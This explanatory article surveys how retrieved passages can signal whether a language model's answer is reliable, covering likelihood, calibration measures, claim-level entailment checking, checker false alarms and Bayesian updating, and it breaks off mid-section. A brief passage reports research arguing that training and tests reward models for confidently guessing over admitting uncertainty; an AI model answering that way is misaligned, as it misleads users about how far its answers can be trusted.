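# Retrieved evidence as a signal of whether a language model's answer is reliable

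## What retrieval adds to a language model and what counts as a reliable answer

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. After training on a very large body of text, it can answer many factual questions from the question alone. The knowledge it uses to do this is called parametric because it is stored in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge stops at the date of the training text, and the source of a given statement is hard to trace. It also has gaps, and models often fill them with fluent but false statements.

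Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses these weaknesses by fetching documents for a question and giving them to the model to answer from. The documents can also serve as evidence about the answer, which is more likely to be right if it agrees with them and less likely if it contradicts them. Both agreement and contradiction can mislead, since documents contain mistakes and a model can misread an accurate document or repeat the errors in a flawed one.

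### From question to answer

A user might ask, "Who designed the Sydney Opera House, and when did it open?" A search component, the retriever, compares the question with every passage in a collection and returns the few that score highest, known as the top-k passages. The system puts them into a prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from that prompt.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One network turned each passage into a vector, a second did the same for the question, and the retriever picked the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. A generator of 400 million parameters then computed the probability of an answer *y* to the question *x* once for each retrieved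 passage *z*, and the system added these up, weighting each passage by the probability the retriever gave it:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Later systems commonly place all the passages in one prompt. In *NOVA*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrieve three passages and ask the model for an answer and a percentage, which is its verbal confidence.

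A model that answers from parametric knowledge alone is called "closed-book". On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the best RAG system from Lewis and colleagues matched a reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the RAG system still got 11.8% of questions right, whereas a program that only copies from passages would have got none. A RAG answer can therefore come from the passages or from the parameters, and readers can't tell which from its wording.

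Retrieval can also be used only to check an answer after the model has written it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) used it this way to build a test set in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They split long answers by small open models into claims, single factual statements that a checker can judge separately, and had a GPT-4o model with web search label each one. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were, so people reviewed all of those claims. Part of that gap is probably due to how few of the claims were false.

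Agreement between an answer and a retrieved passage is stronger evidence that the answer is reliable when the passage was retrieved after the model answered, because the passage cannot have influenced the answer. If the passage was already in the prompt, the model may have just copied it.

### Supported is not the same as true

Suppose the retriever returns two passages about the opera house. One correctly gives the architect as Jørn Utzon and the opening year as 1973. The other contains a mistake and calls Utzon a Norwegian, when he was a Dane. An answer could then include any of these claims:

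| | A passage supports the claim | No passage supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The building opened in 1973. | Construction began in 1959. |
| **False** | The architect was Norwegian. | The architect attended the opening. |

Faithfulness means that a claim follows from the retrieved passages, and factuality means that it is true, whatever the passages contain. The 1959 claim is true even though it doesn't follow from the passages. A checker that looks only at the passages will approve the claim about Utzon's nationality, which follows from them but is false.

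Several well-known test sets count any unsupported statement as a hallucination, which groups the 1959 claim with the invented detail about the ceremony. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this. In one experiment, they used a score of how well passages support an answer to decide which answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to discard. They graded the result on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than discarding at random. The result for the support score was about 0.21 with the passages as retrieved, but it fell to −0.03 after GPT-4o rewrote half of them with plausible errors, such as altered dates and names. With the altered passages, the result was 0.41 for the likelihood of the same answers under the model without any passages. Measuring faithfulness helps find false answers only when the passages are mostly right.

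Experiments also need a working definition of "true", and the usual ones are crude. Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct if its text contains a reference answer, so a reply naming two candidates passes when one of them is right. Exact matching can be too strict. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it rejects a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted spellings.

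### What the model's probabilities measure

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up an answer gives the likelihood of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, its likelihood is about 0.62. Long answers have a low likelihood even when each token is probable. For example, forty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.13. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual correction, which is to take the *T*-th root of the likelihood. In the four-token example, this turns 0.62 into 0.89.

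A RAG answer has two such scores, one with the retrieved passages in the prompt and one without. To get the second, the system removes the passages and the model scores the tokens of the original answer again, so it doesn't have to generate a new one.

Neither number is the probability that the answer is true. "It opened in 1973" and "The opening took place in 1973" make the same claim but have different likelihoods, and a popular mistake can be more likely than an obscure fact. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, traces this to the training objective, which rewards a model for matching its training text and has no term that refers to the world. A high probability therefore indicates that a statement is typical. Even a model with perfectly calibrated next-token predictions could give a high probability to a false statement, because the probability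 that a token comes next is not the probability that an assertion is true.

Likelihood is still informative, within limits. Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured these limits in *When are likely answers right?*, using open Qwen and Olmo models of up to about 8 billion parameters, without retrieval. Across the questions in a single test set, answers with higher likelihood were usually correct more often. The relation was very strong for a set of mathematics problems and weaker for medical and general-knowledge questions. On an instruction-following test, it reversed for models that had only been pretrained. Among repeated answers to the same question, they found no consistent relation. Likelihood may therefore help identify questions on which a model is unreliable, but it looks much less suited to choosing between the model's answer and a conflicting one found in a passage.

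### Measuring a confidence score

Any number attached to an answer can serve as a confidence score, whether it is a likelihood, a stated percentage or a score from comparing the answer with passages. Such a score can be good in two ways.

The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. This is a property of a large set of answers, and it does not identify the 20 wrong ones. To estimate it from limited data, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

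$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $B_m$ is the *m*-th of *M* bins and *N* is the number of answers. Ten invented answers in two bins show the arithmetic:

| Bin | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |
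| 0.5 or below | 0.42 | 0.34, 0.26, 0.18 | 0.30 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.05 |

ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16, and nearly all of it comes from overconfidence in the upper bin. The value depends on where the bin edges fall, which is a known weakness of the measure.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the ten answers it is 0.227, and the two wrong answers with confidences of 0.94 and 0.88 account for almost three quarters of that.

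The second way a score can be good is by ranking right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the common measure of this, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The five right and five wrong answers form 25 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so AUROC is 0.76.

Confidence scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose five right answers each get a confidence of 0.99 and five wrong answers each get 0.95. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.97 and only half of the answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.47 if all ten share a bin and a Brier score of 0.45. If the right answers instead get 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.05, AUROC is still 1, but the Brier score drops to 0.0025. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM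 Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing change of scale preserves AUROC and can change the Brier score. Scores can also be well calibrated but fail to rank answers, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. A system that is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

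Which property matters depends on the use. A user who reads "90% sure" needs calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that a system that only has to decide when to abstain needs a good ranking and a threshold. They describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A curve of risk against coverage shows how the two trade off as the threshold changes. In one of their image-recognition tests, at 60% coverage, the same kind of classifier had a 10% error rate with one confidence score and more than 20% with another.

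In the invented example of ten answers, answering everything gives a risk of 50%. A threshold of 0.5 lowers coverage to 60% and risk to 33%, and a threshold of 0.9 lowers them to 40% and 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.93 leaves two answers, one of them wrong, so risk returns to 50%.

### Two signals and the errors they have to catch

The wrong answer at 0.94 is a confident error, and any threshold on that score that removes it also discards most of the right answers. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without retrieval. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly every time under a direct prompt, then reworded the prompt until it produced mistakes. Between 9% and 43% of the mistakes came with high certainty, depending on the setting. Low certainty is therefore not a reliable warning of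 error, even when the model is able to give the right answer. Asking again does not necessarily help either, because a model can make the same mistake each time.

Language models may hallucinate partly because of how developers train and grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

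Retrieving documents does not fix poor calibration. Liu and colleagues gave retrieved Wikipedia passages to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ECE of the models' verbal confidence, averaged over four question sets, was between 0.41 and 0.58. AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, not far above guessing. It is hard to tell from developers' documents whether the largest commercial models do better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports they checked for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they caution that their review was not exhaustive.

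A RAG system has two kinds of signal that can help detect these errors. Model likelihood is the probability the model itself assigns to the wording of an answer. Retrieval compatibility, as the term is used here, measures how far the retrieved passages support or contradict the answer, typically using a second model that estimates whether a claim follows from a text. Retrieval compatibility is useful because it can be low when likelihood is high. For example, a passage that gives the year as 1973 counts against the answer "1965" even if the model assigns that answer a high probability. But the two signals are not fully independent. Passages in the prompt change the model's probabilities, and a misconception common enough to appear in the training text may also appear in the search index, so a wrong answer can score high on both.

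## Scoring whether retrieved passages support or contradict an answer

An answer of several sentences can agree with a passage on one point and conflict with it on another, and a single verdict on the whole answer loses this detail. Most systems that measure how well an answer agrees with retrieved passages therefore split the answer into claims, compare each claim with each passage, and combine the results into a few scores.

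### Splitting the answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular. It breaks each sentence of a text into "atomic facts", checks each one against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses web search instead. In its system, SAFE, a language model writes search queries for each fact and judges from the results whether the fact is supported.

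A useful claim contains one fact and makes sense on its own. Nobody can check "It opened in 1973" without knowing what "it" refers to, so the splitter has to rewrite it as "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973". FActScore splits an answer sentence by sentence, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues give GPT-4o the whole answer, which they say reduces repetition and ambiguity. A second prompt then finds the words in the answer that each claim came from, so the system can look up the probabilities that the answering model gave those words.

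Some statements can't be checked. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. They collected statements from 14 test sets and had a language model discard the ambiguous and unverifiable ones, about 42% of the total.

It is less clear how finely to split a text. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) cites earlier tests in which breaking sentences into smaller claims, or rewriting them to stand alone, improved accuracy very little. Splitting a longer text into sentences probably matters more. In *GauntletScore* (2026), Hobbs and Hinson describe a checker that their company sells. On a set of news summaries, the checker correctly judged 15 that one of its component models got wrong when judging each summary as a whole. AI agents attributed eight of those 15 cases to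 reading the summary one sentence at a time, but no person checked their analysis.

Later systems kept the splitting but changed the checker. FActScore and SAFE prompted general language models to do the checking. In 2024, researchers released MiniCheck, a family of smaller models trained specifically to decide whether a document supports a claim. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts instead of writing text. Seo and colleagues still use general language models as checkers, with SAFE's prompt.

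### From pairs to three scores

A natural language inference (NLI) model is the classic tool for comparing a claim with a passage. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. A language-model judge can also do this if prompted to give one of these verdicts and a probability. Below, $e_{ij}$ is the probability that passage *j* entails claim *i*, and $d_{ij}$ is the probability that it contradicts the claim.

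Suppose an answer about the Sydney Opera House contains four claims, and the retriever has found three passages. Passage A names Jørn Utzon as the architect and gives 1973 as the opening year. Passage B also names Utzon as the architect but wrongly calls him a Norwegian. Passage C describes the tiles on the roof. A checker might give these invented scores, with entailment before the slash and contradiction after it:

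| Claim | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon designed the building. | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Utzon was Danish. | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| The building opened in 1965. | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Construction began in 1959. | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

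Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, summarise such comparisons with three scores, which can later serve as inputs to a combined estimate of whether the answer is right. They measure the share of claims that at least one passage supports, the strength of the best support for each claim, and the amount of contradiction. For *n* claims, one way to write them is:

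$$\text{claim support rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j e_{ij} \geq 0.5\right]$$

$$\text{mean maximum entailment} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j e_{ij}$$

$$\text{conflict} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j d_{ij}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, only the first claim passes the threshold, so the claim support rate is 1/4 = 0.25. Mean maximum entailment is (0.97 + 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.30, and conflict is (0.03 + 0.94 + 0.96 + 0.12) / 4 = 0.51.

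The first two scores differ most when support is partial. If passage C also mentioned that builders were at work by early 1960, the checker might give the 1959 claim an entailment probability of 0.45. This would raise mean maximum entailment to 0.40 but leave the claim support rate at 0.25. With a probability of 0.55, the claim would pass the threshold and the support rate would double to 0.50.

Averaging also gives a single error little weight. In an answer with twenty claims, one contradicted claim adds at most 0.05 to the conflict score. A stricter system could use the highest contradiction score in the table, here 0.96, or reject any answer that contains an unsupported claim. But a strict rule also magnifies the checker's mistakes. When Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4 Turbo as a checker on summaries of interviews, it underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage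 points and the share of summaries with at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points.

### Why more passages mean more false alarms

Taking the highest contradiction over all passages gives the checker a new chance to make a mistake with each passage. Suppose it wrongly reports a contradiction for 5% of the pairs in which there is none, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false contradiction among *m* pairs is then:

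$$1 - 0.95^m$$

With one claim and five passages, the chance that the checker is wrong about at least one pair is 23%. The example's four claims and three passages make 12 pairs, which raises the chance to 46%. Ten claims and five passages make 50 pairs, which raises it to 92%. For the chance with 50 pairs to fall to 5%, the checker would have to be wrong about only one pair in a thousand.

In practice the errors are correlated. A badly worded claim is likely to cause errors on several passages, so the real figures are probably lower. Each extra passage is also another chance for a false entailment. A system that retrieves twenty passages can therefore have both a higher support rate and a higher conflict score than one that retrieves three, even if the answers are equally good.

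One remedy is to require agreement between checkers. If two checkers each raise false alarms on 5% of pairs, independently of each other, both are wrong on 0.25% of pairs. The chance of at least one false alarm over 50 pairs then drops from 92% with one checker to 12% when both must agree. Hobbs and Hinson use such a rule, accepting a contradiction only when two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, their system kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest component model alone. It also caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported claims, a drop they attribute to the rule.

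Checking passages one at a time also causes the opposite error, missing support that is spread across passages. If one passage names Utzon as the architect and another gives his birthplace as Copenhagen, neither alone entails "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in Copenhagen". Godbole and Jia measured this effect by cutting long documents into chunks and accepting a claim if MiniCheck-7B found support for it in any chunk. They compared these verdicts with the model's verdicts on the full documents. When no single chunk contained all the wording that a claim shared with the document, chunking changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" in more than 10% of cases on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change happened in fewer than 5%.

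### Not mentioned is not the same as contradicted

A checker with only the labels "supported" and "not supported" would group the last three claims in the example together, although only the 1965 claim is false. The passages contain nothing against the 1959 claim, and the conflict over Utzon's nationality comes from a mistake in passage B. A system needs to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, because a better search might find the missing evidence but wouldn't remove a real contradiction.

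*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. $R \models c$ means that the reference text *R* gives enough evidence for claim *c*, and $R \models \neg c$ means that *R* contradicts *c*. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim for which $R \not\models c$. Under a factuality criterion, an answer is a hallucination only if *R* contradicts a claim or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. A true addition that *R* doesn't support, such as the 1959 claim, therefore makes an answer a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factuality criterion.

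In a test of how often this matters, three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 300 questions, and people labelled all 900 answers by the factuality criterion. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters then compared each answer with the short reference answers that came with the question. Between 98% and 99% of its errors were false alarms. It flagged 175 of the 186 Gemma answers that people considered correct. Lowering the threshold helped only somewhat.

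Large language models can also mistake missing evidence for contradiction if the prompt is vague. With a prompt based on faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the Mistral model's 147 correct answers as hallucinations. A prompt that explained the difference between absence and contradiction reduced this to 40, but GPT-5.4 then missed 17 hallucinations, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7 was already close to the human labels under the vague prompt and changed little. Llama-3-8B flagged too few answers and missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations.

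The references in this experiment were short, often just a name, so a full-sentence answer almost always included information they didn't contain. Retrieved passages cover more, so the effect is probably weaker with them. Valjakka and colleagues also point out that faithfulness may be what a developer wants to measure in a RAG system. It is a mistake, however, to report that measurement as factuality.

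Merging the labels "refutes" and "not supported" is still common. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, merge them when training a checker with 1 billion parameters, because they consider refutation rare in this kind of task. Seo and colleagues merge them too. Published accuracy on test sets with merged labels therefore shows how well a checker recognises support, but not how well it recognises contradiction, which the conflict score depends on. Developers also use checkers to reward models during training, where a merged label could discourage models from adding true claims that the passages don't mention, as well as false ones.

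### Reporting an error is not the same as making it

A checker can also go wrong by flagging every mention of a false value, even when the answer only reports what someone else claimed. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this problem in his own earlier experiment. Three language models planned a trip together, and the instructions for one of them, the booking agent, named the wrong destination. A GPT-4o-mini judge compared their messages with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement that was incompatible with them. When the models could read each other's messages, the average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this as a sign that the wrong destination was spreading from one model to the others.

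But many of the messages only pointed out the booking agent's mistake. Rodrigues had three judges from different vendors recheck 1,832 saved messages and separate wrong values that were asserted from those attributed to another source. Sharing messages still raised the rate by 0.20 when every mention was counted, but the change was −0.02, not distinguishable from zero, when only assertions were counted, so he withdrew the original claim.

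The new labels also come from language models, and nobody has yet checked them against human judgements. All the messages come from one experimental set-up with 13 scenarios, and some later trials showed a small increase in false assertions. Still, the two counts differ so much that it is hard to trust a judge that ignores who is making a claim.

The same error can happen in a RAG system when an answer reports that passages disagree. For example, an answer might include the sentence "One guidebook gives 1965, but the building opened in 1973". If the splitter extracts the claim "The building opened in 1965", the checker will find a contradiction even though the answer is correct.

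### How checkers misread a passage

The invented pairs below show several ways in which a checker can go wrong even when it has the right labels:

| Problem | Passage | Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Utzon designed the roof shells. | Utzon designed the whole building. | Neither |
| Date | An article from 1960 expects an opening in 1963. | The building opened in 1973. | Neither |
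| Negation | Because of delays, the building did not open in 1965. | The building opened in 1965. | Contradiction |
| Units | The tallest shell reaches 67 metres. | The tallest shell reaches about 220 feet. | Entailment |
| Same name | "The opera house opened in 1966", from an article about New York | The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. | Neither |

In the scope and negation examples, most of the claim's words come from the passage, and such overlap can mislead checkers. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their word pairs that also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. The checkers also tended to reject supported claims that were worded differently from the document.

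Negation and time are particularly hard to handle in scientific text. Rao and colleagues found that negation and time accounted for 32.8% of ThinknCheck's errors on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Excessive caution accounted for another 41.4%.

Checkers are even worse at arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 short documents and claims, half of them with a wrong result. MiniCheck-7B judged 51.3% correctly and ThinknCheck 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Extra training on scientific and arithmetic examples raised ThinknCheck's result to 61.0%. Converting units is simpler, but a checker this poor at arithmetic may well fail at it too.

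Simple rules don't necessarily help. Hobbs and Hinson added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. The test set has about 3.5 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out relative to the size of each group.

Confusion between things with the same name often starts when the retriever cuts an article into passages, because the sentence that identifies the subject may end up in a different passage from the one the checker receives. Putting the article's title before each passage, as Fadeeva and colleagues do in their prompts for short answers, restores some of that information.

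### Small checkers and language-model judges

Researchers usually compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. Each checker's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

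| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Entailment model, 355 million parameters | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General language model | 77.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Specialised checker, 7 billion parameters | 77.4 |
| ThinknCheck | Specialised checker, 1 billion parameters | 78.1 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.5 |
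| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 79.5 |

Hobbs and Hinson took the last two figures from the leaderboard in November 2026, and the others come from Rao and colleagues. AlignScore is the oldest specialised checker in the table. According to *InFi-Check* (2026), it was trained on several tasks, including inference and question answering. It is clearly weaker than the others but small enough to run on every claim-passage pair.

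Above AlignScore, model size matters surprisingly little. ThinknCheck has a seventh of MiniCheck-7B's parameters and does slightly better, apparently because it writes a short explanation before its verdict. Rao and colleagues also trained a version that gives only the verdict, which scored 57.5. Hobbs and Hinson tried an unnamed frontier model on their sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6, about the same as the best decision models on the full set.

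Progress has also been uneven across datasets. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that MiniCheck-7B scored 84.0 on RAGTruth, which contains text that models wrote from supplied documents, and 59.2 on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from specialists. The newer nimble-v4-max scores 90.5 on RAGTruth but only 60.4 on ExpertQA, where even the newest checkers do little better than guessing.

Judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, had several models judge 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth. Perplexity's decision model and OpenAI's general model gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. The decision model wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound responses and missed 31.5% of the hallucinations, while gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%. The test cost about 9 cents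 with the decision model and about 11 dollars with gpt-6-sol. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missed errors might still prefer gpt-6-sol, but one who shows warnings to users might prefer the decision model because it raises fewer false alarms.

Checkers with similar scores also disagree about individual claims. Godbole and Jia compared the claims that GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-7B flagged as unsupported. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. An answer's score can therefore depend heavily on the choice of checker.

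Part of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Seo and colleagues searched 1,749 examples for doubtful labels, picking out cases where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and gave sound reasons. People then reviewed 344 of these cases and judged 117 to be mislabelled (6.7% of all the examples) and another 159 to be ambiguous (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, a claim about the "Red Devils" was supported only if the reader knew this was a nickname for Manchester United. In others, the verdict depended on whether 1,000 is an acceptable rounding of 1,000.3.

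Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth place among nine models, behind larger models such as OpenAI's o1. The changes may slightly favour general language models, because four similar models had chosen which labels to question, although Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking. With this many doubtful labels, differences of a point or two between checkers are weak evidence that one is better.

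Fadeeva and colleagues tested AlignScore on short answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using five Wikipedia passages per question. AlignScore alone was a weak predictor of whether an answer was true, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.68 on four sets of questions.

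## How much agreement or contradiction should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, can convert the result of comparing an answer with retrieved passages into the probability that the answer is right. A conflict score of 0.51 doesn't give that probability by itself. The formula also requires the prior, which is the probability before the comparison that the answer is right, and the rates at which right answers and wrong answers each get that comparison result.

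### The update in odds

Let *R* mean that the answer is right, *W* that it is wrong, and *E* the result of the comparison. Bayes' rule gives the chance of each, once *E* is known:

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(R)\,P(E \mid R)}{P(E)} \qquad P(W \mid E) = \frac{P(W)\,P(E \mid W)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes *P(E)*:

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid W)}$$

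The fractions on the right are the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, and their product is the posterior odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies the same formula to any checker that accepts or rejects answers. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its verdict leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some type of question, and a system searches for passages after each answer. With invented rates, 1,000 answers might divide like this:

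| Result of the search | Right answers (700) | Wrong answers (300) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 560 (80%) | 30 (10%) | 8 | 560/590 = 0.95 |
| Contradiction | 35 (5%) | 180 (60%) | 1/12 | 35/215 = 0.16 |
| Silence | 105 (15%) | 90 (30%) | 1/2 | 105/195 = 0.54 |

The formula gives the same results. A chance of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Agreement multiplies these odds by 8, giving 18.7, which is a chance of 0.95.

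How much agreement should raise the estimate depends mainly on how rarely the passages agree with wrong answers. If they agreed with 90% of right answers instead of 80%, the estimate would stay at about 0.95. Reducing the share of wrong answers they agree with from 10% to 5% would raise it to 0.97.

The updated estimate also depends on the prior. An answer that starts with a 0.95 chance of being right still has a 0.61 chance after a contradiction as strong as the one in the table, and an answer that starts at 0.30 reaches only 0.77 after agreement.

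### What silence is worth

Silence, where the passages neither support nor contradict the answer, lowers the estimate in the example because it is twice as common for wrong answers as for right ones. That ratio seems plausible for well-documented subjects, where a true statement usually appears somewhere.

When a search finds nothing, how much the estimate should fall depends on what the collection covers. For an obscure subject, the search might find nothing for 79% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, so finding nothing would lower the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.68. For a famous building in a good encyclopedia, the rates might be 2% and 20%, and finding nothing would lower the estimate from 0.70 to 0.19.

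Some systems go further and treat a lack of supporting evidence as refutation. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes a prompt with the instruction to answer "refute" if a thorough reading of the retrieved passages finds nothing to support a claim. That is reasonable only if those passages would almost certainly contain some support for the claim if it were true.

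Missing support can also add up across many sources. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives an example in which each source supports a true conclusion 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the conclusion starts with a 0.20 chance of being true. If two of three sources support it, that chance rises to 0.39. If two of six do, it falls to about 0.001, because the other four could have supported the conclusion but didn't. A system that only counts supporting sources would treat the two cases as equal.

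Wu warns that this result may not carry over to retrieval, where a passage that the search didn't return might still mention the claim. Many returned passages also wouldn't be expected to mention the claim even if it were true. A passage about roof tiles would probably leave out the architect's nationality whether the claim was true or not, so the omission has a ratio close to 1.

### Checking an answer against its own passages

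In the example so far, the search came after the answer. Now suppose the passages were already in the prompt and the model copied its answer from them. The passages might agree with 97% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, because most wrong answers repeat a mistake from a passage or use an accurate passage that answers a different question. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.90, or 1.08, so agreement raises the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.72.

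If 0.70 is the accuracy of answers written with passages, it already includes any help the passages gave the model, even if that help was large. Raising the estimate a lot because the answer agrees with the passages would count the same evidence twice.

A check of this kind mostly tests whether an answer is faithful to its passages, so it can still catch one that departs from them. In the example, 3% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones lack agreement, which lowers the estimate for those answers to 0.41. But they make up only 51 of every 1,000 answers, and the check can't separate right from wrong among the other 949. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore first estimate whether a claim is faithful, then estimate whether it is true, using one method for faithful claims and another for unfaithful ones.

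A new search can find more evidence. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that plan their own searches, points out that searching again can't correct a claim if the collection doesn't contain the relevant facts.

A second search also adds no new evidence if it returns the same passages. Searching a different collection helps, and so does leaving the proposed answer out of the query. The query "When did the Sydney Opera House open?" can return pages with any date, whereas "Sydney Opera House opened 1965" is more likely to return pages that give that wrong date.

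### Source reliability as part of the ratio

Unreliable passages contradict right answers more often than reliable ones do, so their contradiction is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. If poor sources contradict 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the ratio is 2/3, and contradiction lowers the estimate from 0.70 to 0.61. With the better sources in the first example, contradiction lowered it to 0.16.

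For a yes/no question, the ratio follows directly from the source's reliability *r*, the chance that what it states is correct. A source that addresses the question contradicts a right answer when the source is wrong, and contradicts a wrong answer when the source is right. The ratios are therefore:

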